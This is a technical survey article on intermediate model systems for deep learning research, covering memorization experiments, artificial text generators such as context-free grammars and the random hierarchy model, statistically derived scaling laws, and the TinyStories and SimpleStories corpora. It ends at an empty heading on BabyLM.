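# Intermediate model systems for studying deep learning, between toy tasks and frontier language models

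## What is an intermediate model system, and why build one?

An intermediate model system is a neural network, together with its training data and training procedure, that researchers study in place of a much larger one, as biologists study fruit flies and mice in place of people. It sits between toy models and frontier models. Toy models are networks and tasks simple enough to analyse completely, often with equations. Frontier models are the largest and most capable language models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. An intermediate system has to be richer than a toy model but cheap enough for a research group to train many times, changing one thing each time.

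### How a language model is made

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are the units in which the model processes text. Each is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. The model computes the probabilities with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The way the layers are arranged is called the architecture. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, which alternates attention layers, where information moves between tokens, with layers that process each token separately.

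Training starts from random parameters. The network reads text, and at every position it pays a penalty, the loss, that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. An optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the step size. The learning rate is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training begins. Pretraining is a long run of these steps over a huge general corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers.

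A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it goes through post-training. One post-training method, supervised fine-tuning, applies the pretraining loss to a much smaller set of example answers. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more probable. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let researchers see when an ability appeared or restart training partway through with different data.

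Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, rebuilt this whole pipeline at small scale using chess. Four tokens encode each move (the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a flag for events such as check), and the vocabulary has 81 tokens. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and first learned to predict the moves in human games. Fine-tuning then taught them to write out candidate lines of play before choosing one. In the last stage, they attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

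### Why the large models are hard to study

The position paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reduces a deep learning system to an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule, and points out that none of these is hidden. An experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. On this view, the obstacle to a theory is the system's complexity.

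That holds for whoever trains the model. Outsiders have the further problem that developers leave much undisclosed. Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of what companies disclose, down from 58 the year before. The two scores are not fully comparable, since the new edition added indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, and many of the gaps have lasted three years, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

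Even with full disclosure, experiments on modern systems would be expensive. These systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens, and a controlled experiment needs at least two training runs that differ in one respect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments*, citing earlier cost studies, that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model, rather than the final training run. Shen and colleagues turned to chess partly because of this expense, and partly because a vast, uncontrolled corpus makes it hard to tell whether a behaviour came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

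Toy models have neither problem. A deep linear network, for example, is a neural network with every nonlinear operation removed, so it only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Under suitable assumptions, its training can be solved exactly, and the solution shows that it learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. Ordinary networks often learn in a similar order, from simple to complex, so the result is a useful guide. Other simplifications, such as linearized networks, lose more. A linearized network approximates the real one with a linear expansion around its starting weights. Its test error can be predicted accurately, but its internal representations hardly change during training, which Simon and colleagues count among its critical departures from reality. Deep linear networks also leave out some of what language models do, such as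 learning grammar and recalling facts.

In research on memorization, or what models retain from their training text, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) places most earlier work at two ends of a spectrum. At one end are controlled studies of small models with synthetic or templated text, which measure precisely but use models quite unlike commercial ones. At the other are observational studies of large finished models, which usually can't establish cause. If a model can recite a sentence, for example, it is often unclear whether the model saw it many times or the sentence is just easy to reproduce. *Hubble*'s suite of open models, trained with text inserted at randomized rates, is an attempt to fill the gap between these two kinds of study.

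### Liu's defence of toy models

In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026), the physics-trained AI researcher Ziming Liu argues that toy models serve several purposes, which critics tend to conflate. A physicist can simplify the model but not nature, whereas an AI researcher can simplify the model, the data, both or neither.

Researchers study simple networks on simple data to gain quantitative and sometimes exact understanding. Much of machine learning theory addresses this case because theorems need strong assumptions. Training a complex network on simple data lets researchers study a language model's abilities one at a time. Training a simple network on complex data tests a guess about the data. For example, if a network with a built-in symmetry fits well, the data probably have that symmetry. Complex networks on complex data are mainstream AI. Liu uses "toy" broadly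 to mean everything else, so even a full-sized transformer trained on artificial sentences counts as one.

Liu then addresses the common complaint that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or work there for entirely different reasons. Liu proposes interpolating between the two by building a series of systems from the toy to the real model, changing one feature at a time. If the two ends behave differently, the behavior must change somewhere along the series, and finding where shows which feature matters. In one project that Liu supervised, an image generator behaved oddly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the odd behavior with a tiny network and two-dimensional points, but could not tell whether the cause was the same, because the measurement used on the toy did not carry over to the image generator. Liu suggested keeping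 the large network and cutting the dataset to ten photographs, one for each class.

An earlier post, *What's the difference* (January 2026), says that a phenomenon seen in small models can become more pronounced, fade, or turn into something else as models grow. Advocates of scale who dismiss small experiments assume it will fade. Liu is betting on the other two outcomes, but concedes that the advocates of scale would have the better case if everything faded.

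This is more a research plan than a rebuttal. Interpolation can show where toy findings stop transferring, but it does not make them transfer, and it requires affordable systems between toy and frontier models. The same January post acknowledges that universities cannot pay to train the largest models, so extending the work to those models depends on companies opening them or at least reporting what they observe.

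### Control, cost and resemblance

An intermediate model system should offer control and resemblance to frontier models. Control means that the experimenter knows everything that went into a training run and can change one part while keeping the rest fixed, including the order of the data and the random seed. Resemblance means that the system shares the features of a frontier model that matter for the question and is capable enough to show the behaviour being studied.

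The third is the compute needed for the whole experiment, which can be large even when each run is small. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million parameters in under an hour each on a single graphics processor. But small models were so sensitive to their hyperparameters that they had to try 256 settings at each model size to obtain an accurate scaling law (the curve that relates loss to model size and data), and no law was visible with only 4 settings per size.

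These demands conflict. Artificial text is inexpensive and gives almost complete control, since the experimenter's own program writes it, but it leaves out most of what people put into language. Web text resembles frontier training data more closely but gives less control, because the corpus may already contain the passage a researcher plans to insert. Wei and colleagues searched their corpus and removed 7,540 documents for that reason. Adding parameters and tokens brings a system closer to the frontier but reduces the number of runs a budget allows. Downloading a finished model is nearly free and gives strong resemblance, but nobody can rerun its training with a different corpus.

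An intermediate model system is therefore a compromise that keeps enough of all three to study a particular question. The chess models resemble frontier models in their stages of training but hardly at all in their training data. They are reasonable stand-ins for studying how reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, but poor ones for studying how a model learns to reproduce a news article verbatim.

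### An example: how often must a model see a fact?

Suppose the question is how many times a model has to meet a fact in training before it remembers it. At the toy end, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed a transformer with one layer. There are $V$ tokens, each with exactly one correct partner, and a "fact" is one such pairing. Every training example is a sequence of $L$ random tokens, one of which carries a marker, and the network has to pick out the marked token and name its partner. The team proved that three steps of gradient descent suffice for near-perfect accuracy if a signal term outweighs several sources of noise. For the noise from the random weights in the network's middle layer, the condition is

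$$\frac{1}{V L^2} \gtrsim \frac{1}{N d \sqrt{m}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of dimensions in a token's representation, $m$ the width of the middle layer, and $\gtrsim$ ignores logarithmic factors. Each fact comes up about $N/V$ times, so the condition rearranges to

$$\frac{N}{V} \gtrsim \frac{L^2}{d\sqrt{m}}$$

Where this noise dominates, doubling the sequence length quadruples the number of exposures needed per fact, and doubling the dimension of the representations halves it. $N$ must also be at least roughly $V \log V$ for every fact to be likely to appear, because the examples are drawn at random. For a thousand facts, that means about seven exposures per fact on average.

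That answer is about as exact as one can be, but it concerns pairs of tokens. With intermediate systems, researchers can measure how many repetitions it takes to memorize actual text. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages. They mixed in groups of 500 book passages that appeared between 1 and 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, no model reproduced the next 50 exactly unless the passage had appeared at least 8 times in training. After 32 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 46 passages perfectly for 8,000 tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model's best result was a single passage, for 3,000 tokens.

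The number of copies a model needs to see in training depends on whether the experimenter tests its ability to recite a passage or its knowledge of a fact. In the Hubble models, 16 copies of an invented biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 100 billion tokens, to supply a missing detail almost every time, provided the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) instead used a control program that kept adjusting how often facts about fictional entities appeared in training, so that the model's knowledge of them followed a planned curve.

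In all three cases the experimenters set the frequencies themselves, so they can attribute differences in recall to repetition. Observational studies support weaker conclusions, even when the corpus is public. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, from early checkpoints onward, the open OLMo model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in its training data. But frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways that affect recall. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), a related study of how exposure shapes a model's internal representations, explicitly draws no causal conclusions because of the cost of retraining on altered data.

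*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Outsiders cannot count how often a frontier model saw each fact in training, so the paper used page views as a rough substitute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could produce 95–98% of the facts when prompted with the original text leading up to them, but failed to recall 26–34% when asked plain questions, in varied wordings and directions, without a chance to reason first. Rarity hurt recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, and could directly recall 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively. The one-layer transformer could not have revealed this gap between storage and recall, because each of its facts has only one question.

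Substitutes for frequency also have problems. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of published works on a topic explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. But a topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn, and the team acknowledges that its measure cannot separate the two.

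The figure of 16 copies does not carry over directly to a frontier model, which is larger and trained on more data. Llama 3, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the largest Hubble corpus. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorize from fewer copies but larger corpora dilute each copy, so the two effects work in opposite directions. An intermediate system can measure each effect over a limited range, but the figure for a frontier model remains an extrapolation.

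### The main proposals

Some researchers generate artificial text whose statistics match those of natural language. They often use a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds sentences as trees by applying rewriting rules, each with its own probability. Others simplify natural text, for instance into stories that use only words a small child knows. Still others compare architectures on small artificial tasks before paying for a large training run.

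Fully open model families such as Pythia and OLMo are trained on natural text and released with their training data and checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Insertion experiments, such as those in Hubble, add chosen text to a pretraining corpus at known frequencies. Data ablations remove a whole topic from the corpus and compare the resulting model with one trained on a corpus that kept it. Because each of these training runs is expensive, Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in a single run.

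To study post-training, researchers can use small pipelines like the chess models to follow a network from its first training game to its last reward. Other experiments alter a base model, the model before post-training, to see how reinforcement learning then changes it. Simon and colleagues also propose collecting phenomena that recur across many different networks and requiring theories to explain them, which doesn't need a new system.

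## How is artificial text matched to the statistics of natural language?

A program that generates artificial text can copy only some properties of real text, so its designer has to choose which. The usual targets are word frequencies, the dependence between distant words, and the nesting of phrases inside clauses and clauses inside sentences. Word frequencies are the easiest to copy, but matching them is very weak evidence that the artificial text resembles real text in other ways.

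### Zipf's law and the random typist

If one ranks the words of a large corpus from most to least frequent, the word at rank $r$ turns up with a probability of roughly

$$p(r) \propto r^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

Word frequencies in natural language follow Zipf's law. The tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one, and many words appear only once or twice. Any generator of artificial text can reproduce this pattern if it samples words from such a distribution.

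Random typing obeys it too, as George Miller and Benoit Mandelbrot noticed in the 1950s. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives the result for a typist who hits the space bar with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of $m$ letters at random. Whatever lies between two spaces counts as a word. There are $m^k$ possible words of $k$ letters, and each has the probability

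$$\pi_k = \frac{q(1-q)^{k-1}}{m^k}$$

An extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by $m$ and makes each of them rarer by a slightly larger factor, $m/(1-q)$. Short words take the top ranks, so the word at rank $r$ has about $\ln r / \ln m$ letters. Substituting that for $k$ gives a power law with

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln m}$$

When the typist chooses among 26 letters and hits the space bar one time in five, $\alpha$ is about 1.07, close to the value for real languages, yet the output has no grammar or meaning. Berman therefore treats it as a null model, a baseline to subtract before concluding that a text has linguistic structure. Shuffling all the words of a novel similarly preserves every word frequency but destroys all structure that depends on word order.

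Word frequencies matter for some questions. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model that predicts each token from the one before it, through a layer of limited width. They used the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent to derive how the error falls as the layer widens, and their curves closely matched experiments on two natural-language datasets, WikiText2 and OpenWebText. Artificial text for studying this effect needs to follow Zipf's law but needs few other properties of natural language.

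### Dependence at a distance

Detecting what the shuffle destroys takes a statistic about pairs of symbols. The standard one is mutual information, the number of bits that one symbol $X$ provides about another symbol $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The mutual information between two characters in a text is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if the two are independent. Lin and Tegmark (2016) measured it in English Wikipedia, a French corpus and articles from the magazine Slate in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*. In all three, it fell roughly as a power of the distance between the characters.

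Simple generators cannot reproduce this power-law decay of mutual information. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, and Lin and Tegmark proved that mutual information then decays exponentially with distance, even if the chain has hidden states. Between distances of 10 and 1,000 symbols, mutual information falls by a factor of 100 under a power law with exponent 1, but by a factor of about $10^{30}$ under an exponential that halves every 10 symbols. A chain whose next symbol depends on many previous ones could imitate the power law over a limited range, but with an alphabet of 4 and a memory of 1,000 symbols it would need more than $10^{602}$ parameters.

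A generator could match a pairwise curve without matching ordinary prose, because most of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French sample and from HTML-like markup in the Wikipedia sample.

Language models now allow measurements on whole passages. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier text falls roughly as one over the distance in each of ten corpora, so each tenfold range of distances contributes about the same total influence. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured how much a passage helps to predict the next passage of the same length in 500 old books and 500 long scientific documents. They scored the second passage with and without the first, using four open Llama and Qwen models, and took the difference. This difference grew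 as a power of passage length, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for science. At 0.6, doubling the length of both passages raises the shared information by about half. The growth did not level off over three orders of magnitude.

The team also varied the lengths of the two passages separately, and after rescaling, the results fell onto a single curve. This is a stricter test than a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The result implies that dependencies between paragraphs or chapters have the same statistical form as dependencies between neighbouring phrases, which a faithful generator of artificial text would have to reproduce. The figures are proxies because they come from the predictions of imperfect models, though the results from the four models agreed closely.

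Computer code and proofs in the formal language Lean behaved differently from prose. In code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed constant up to about a kilobyte, then began to shrink. A generator tuned to prose is therefore a poor match for code.

### Why a tree gives slow decay

Nested structure is a target in its own right, and it also produces the slow decay. The standard tool for generating it is the probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, which has five parts:

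- terminal symbols, the tokens that appear in the finished text
- nonterminal symbols, which are hidden and stand for units such as a noun phrase
- a start symbol
- rules, each of which replaces one nonterminal with a string of symbols
- a probability for each rule, with the probabilities for each nonterminal adding up to 1

Generation begins with the start symbol and applies rules until only terminals remain. "Context-free" means the choice of rule depends only on the symbol, not on its neighbours.

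Suppose every symbol has two children. Two tokens that stand $\tau$ places apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about $\log_2 \tau$ generations up, so the path between them through the tree has about $\Delta = 2\log_2\tau$ steps. Dependence weakens by a constant factor at each step, just as it does along a Markov chain. If that factor is $2^{-g}$, then

$$I(\tau) \sim 2^{-g\Delta} = 2^{-2g\log_2\tau} = \tau^{-2g}$$

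If $g = 1/2$, each doubling of the distance $\tau$ in the text adds two steps to the path through the tree and halves the mutual information, so information falls as $1/\tau$. Information still decays exponentially with distance in the tree, but that distance grows only logarithmically with distance in the text. Lin and Tegmark turned this argument into a proof that some PCFGs have power-law correlations.

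Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, generated strings of 1,024 tokens from binary trees and measured the mutual information between the last token and each earlier one. The information falls in steps as distance grows, with one step for all the tokens that meet the last one at the same ancestor, and the overall decline follows a power law. The power law persisted when they changed the sampling temperature, a setting that makes each choice of token more predictable or more random. A designer who uses a tree evidently does not have to tune the probabilities to get slow decay.

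### The random hierarchy model

General PCFGs are hard to analyse. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduced a simpler family, the random hierarchy model. Every symbol has the same number of children, every branch has the same depth, and each level has its own vocabulary. The designer draws the rules at random, but no two symbols may have rules with the same right-hand side.

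Here is a small grammar of this kind, with 3 symbols at each level, 2 binary rules per symbol and 3 levels of rules:

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Top | A → DE or FD; B → EE or DF; C → FE or DD |
| Middle | D → GH or IG; E → HH or GI; F → II or HG |
| Bottom | G → xy or zz; H → yx or xz; I → zy or xx |

One derivation is A → DE → GHGI → xyxzzzxx. Generating a string means choosing one of 3 symbols at the top and then expanding 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 symbols, with 2 options for each, which gives $3 \times 2^7 = 384$ derivations. Since no two symbols share a production, a reader who knows the rules can recover the unique derivation of each string, so the 384 derivations yield 384 different strings. About 6% of the $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible eight-token strings are therefore valid.

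Each level allows only 6 of the 9 possible pairs. A learner that knows only the bottom rules can narrow the 6,561 possible strings to 1,296. Learning the middle rules as well reduces them to 576, and adding the top rules leaves 384.

In this grammar xy and zz are "synonyms", because both stand for G and either can replace the other in a valid string. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn by grouping synonyms together. The task was to name the top symbol given the tokens, and the number of training strings required was about

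$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

where $n_c$ is the number of top symbols, $m$ the number of rules per symbol and $L$ the number of levels. With ten top symbols, ten binary rules per symbol and three levels, that is 10,000 strings out of 100 million. Networks with only two layers needed a number proportional to the total. The threshold for deep networks is the point at which the correlation between a group of tokens and the top symbol rises above the noise of a finite sample.

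Learning to predict tokens takes more data than learning to name the top symbol. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) estimated that token prediction needs about $v m^{L+1}$ strings, where $v$ is the number of symbols per level, because each unresolved rule between a group of tokens and the target multiplies the data needed by $m$. They also proved that a method that predicts its own inferred hidden symbols can recover every level below the top from about $v m^3$ strings, whatever the depth. With ten symbols ($v$), ten rules ($m$) and five levels ($L$), that is ten million strings for token prediction and ten thousand for the other method, ignoring constants. A controlled grammar makes such comparisons possible, but the proof covers only this grammar, not English.

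A fixed tree removes one of the main difficulties of parsing real sentences, finding where phrases begin and end. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) restores this difficulty by giving every symbol some rules with two children and some with three. With $L$ levels, sentences then have between $2^L$ and $3^L$ tokens, or 8 to 27 for three levels. A learner can no longer cut the string into pairs, and the same tokens may fit more than one tree. English is also ambiguous in this way. For example, "the complex houses" looks like a noun phrase until the next words show that "houses" is the verb.

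Parley and colleagues predicted how the required data would grow with the vocabulary and the number of rules. They then trained transformers and convolutional networks, which scan a string with small repeated filters, again to name the top symbol. When they divided each training-set size by the predicted requirement, the learning curves for different vocabularies lined up. All branches still have the same depth, so these grammars cannot repeatedly nest a clause inside another of the same kind, as English can.

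The random hierarchy model also doesn't reproduce Zipf's law, because its rules are equally likely. Grammars with unequal random probabilities and no fixed tree come closer to natural language. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives a theory of these grammars that reproduces Zipf's law, the growth of vocabulary with text length, and the way uncertainty about the next token depends on context length in large language models. But the symbols in all these grammars refer to nothing, so no string is true or false, and no fact can be stated in two different wordings. These grammars therefore can't be used to study the gap between storing a fact and recalling it.

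### Does hierarchy produce the same machinery?

The goal of matching statistics is for networks trained on artificial text to develop the same internal mechanisms as networks trained on natural text. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, tested three mechanisms that other researchers had found in ordinary language models.

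An induction head is an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. A function vector is a pattern of internal activity that encodes a task the model has inferred from examples in its prompt. Adding the vector to the model's activity on a different prompt makes the model perform the task there. In the Hydra effect, later parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did.

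The team first used small six-layer transformers with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each sequence had 16 segments. In the hierarchical version, a hidden variable for the whole sequence influenced a hidden variable for each segment, and the last token of a segment depended on both. In the flat version, the team removed the sequence-wide variable and kept the surface statistics. Across ten pairs of training runs, all three mechanisms were much stronger with hierarchical data and close to zero with flat data ($p < 0.001$) when the team measured the Hydra effect by disabling one attention head at a time. When they disabled whole layers instead, the difference in the Hydra effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

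For function vectors, the contrast was almost guaranteed, because the score measures how much activity from earlier segments helps the network predict the final answer, and earlier segments in the flat data contain nothing that could help. The experiment therefore compares sequences with long-range dependence to sequences without it, and doesn't test hierarchy against another source of long-range dependence.

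The larger experiment used models of 17 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. One generator was an n-gram process, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The other built documents from sections, paragraphs and sentences, which were simple statements and questions made of subjects, verbs and objects. It also reshuffled the word rankings for every document, which made the grammar context-sensitive, since a word common in one document might be rare in the next. Both generators used Zipf distributions. For comparison with natural text, the team examined checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

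| | N-gram text | Hierarchical text | Natural text (OLMo-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Absent | Sharp rise at about 6,000 steps | Present, with a similar trajectory |
| Function vectors | No scores shown; the model did not learn from its prompt | Rise from about 6,000 steps | No measurement, to save compute |
| Hydra effect, by layer | Absent | Present, stronger than in OLMo-1B | Present |

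The hierarchical model had also learned its grammar. In its middle layers, distances between word representations matched distances in the true parse tree well enough to recover about 90% of the tree's links.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy drives all three phenomena. The evidence is strongest for induction heads, because models trained on artificial and natural text developed them along similar paths. For the Hydra effect, the large-scale comparison relies on the layer-by-layer measurement, which gave a weak signal in the small models. Function vectors were not compared with natural text, so the match with OLMo-1B covers only the other two phenomena.

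The two generators differ in more than hierarchy. The n-gram process used Zipf exponents centred on 2.0, against 1.0 for the hierarchical one, so common tokens are far more dominant in the n-gram text. Reshuffling the word rankings for each document also makes the preceding text useful for prediction, even without a parse tree. Earlier work cited by Rohweder and colleagues had linked learning from the prompt to Zipf's law and to words whose meaning or frequency changes with context. A generator with document-specific word rankings but no nested sentences would separate these explanations.

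The hierarchical text is also meaningless. The generator picks a verb without regard to the subject, so the equivalent of "the dog barked" is no more likely than the equivalent of "the spoon barked". This matters little for studying induction heads, which copy patterns regardless of meaning, but it rules out experiments on knowledge or plausibility.

### Predicting a scaling law from measured text

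A theory developed from the random hierarchy model can also be tested on natural text. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) showed that a finite training set reveals correlations only up to a certain distance, which grows with the amount of data. With more data, a network can therefore use longer contexts and infer deeper levels of the tree. They conjectured that the same holds for natural language, and found support for this in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles.

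*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable properties of a corpus to predict a scaling exponent. The exponent describes how fast a model's loss falls with more training data when neither model size nor compute is the limit.

The strength of the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, chance coincidences produce false correlations of size about $P^{-1/2}$, so a real correlation is detectable only if it is larger than that. Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance:

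$$n^*(P) \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The other property is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous $n$, which approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within the usable distance, its remaining excess loss comes from the context it cannot yet use. Substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives

$$\text{loss} - \text{floor} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

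The team tested this formula on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText they measured $\gamma = 0.265$ and $\beta = 0.94$, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. With these exponents, ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the excess loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText.

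Transformers trained from scratch behaved much as predicted. On WikiText, exponents fitted to the learning curve agreed with the prediction within the margins of error at all 8 data sizes. On TinyStories, they agreed for fits that used up to 10 of the first 12 points. The theory also implies that the learning curves for different context lengths merge into one when rescaled by the two exponents, and to a good approximation they did.

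The agreement in the exponent is impressive, whereas a power law alone would be weak evidence. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which power-law learning curves appeared on random walks over graphs, data with no power laws built in. Their prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it still depends partly on neural networks. There are too many possible contexts to measure $\gamma$ by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of the models trained on the most data. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

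Even at the largest data sizes tested, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. Measurements by Lufkin and colleagues offer some support for extending the $\gamma$ part of the formula to longer contexts. Their estimates of the corresponding exponent lie between 0.27 and 0.38, close to the values here, and hold for much longer contexts, though in different corpora. The part that depends on correlations between tokens is less secure, because in WikiText these correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the tests used only the short-range rate. If the theory is right, the scaling exponent for text like WikiText should change once a training set is large enough for the model to use context beyond that distance.

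## Can simplified or artificial text stand in for natural text?

Researchers build artificial grammars by starting from rules and adding structure until the output resembles language in some respect. They can also simplify ordinary language until a very small model can learn it. The best-known attempt is TinyStories, one of the two corpora on which Cagnetta and colleagues tested their scaling formula.

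### TinyStories and its successor

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, asked why language models with around 125 million parameters rarely wrote more than a few coherent words. English might be too complex for networks of that size, or the training corpora might be too broad, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn a huge number of facts along with the grammar. To test this, they kept the training text in English but removed most of its breadth.

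TinyStories used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Asking for many stories produced very repetitive ones, so each prompt also specified a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 words, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. One prompt with "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" produced a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until the roof falls in during a storm.

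The models trained on these stories had between about 1 million and 80 million parameters. GPT-4 scored their continuations of about 50 story openings out of 10. Width here means the number of dimensions in each token's representation.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 12 layers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| TinyStories, width 128, 12 layers | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
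| TinyStories, width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Grammar stopped improving first during training, and even fairly small models mastered it. Width seemed to matter more for knowing facts, and the number of layers for keeping track of the story. In one test, models continued a story in which Lily asks her mother for a dog and her mother refuses. A model with 2.5 million parameters had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

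The breadth of natural text was therefore a large part of the problem. The margin over GPT-2 shows little else, because GPT-2 was trained on web text but tested only on children's stories. GPT-4 also helped write the training corpus and then graded the outputs, so the scores may partly reflect how much the text sounds like GPT-4.

Eldan and Li also reported that the attention heads and neurons of their smallest models had roles that were unusually easy to interpret, and interpretability researchers began using their corpus, TinyStories. In *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, a team trained models on it because it allows fast prototyping. They expected only simple circuits to form, such as the one that completes "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the sentence.

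A network trained on a corpus as narrow as TinyStories learns the quirks of that corpus. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of the TinyStories stories, along with duplicates and stray characters from encoding errors. In the weights of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, they found that the strongest link between any two tokens ran from the start-of-story marker to "once", and that stray characters accounted for roughly 6–10% of the strongest links. A researcher who didn't know the corpus could easily mistake these patterns for general properties of language models.

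Their replacement, SimpleStories, contains about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese, written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt sets a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, as well as the type and first letter of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of the stories. The models range from 1.25 million to 35 million parameters, and each trains in 12 hours on one graphics processor. They all outscored the older TinyStories-33M, which has 68 million parameters including its embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. But much of that improvement came from replacing GPT-2's vocabulary with a new 4,096-token one, which raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100. The team did not build a matching vocabulary for TinyStories, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the better corpus.

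Both corpora exclude most factual knowledge by design. They are useful for studying grammar, simple reasoning and the circuits behind them, but poorly suited to studying how a model memorizes documents or stores facts about the world.

### BabyLM

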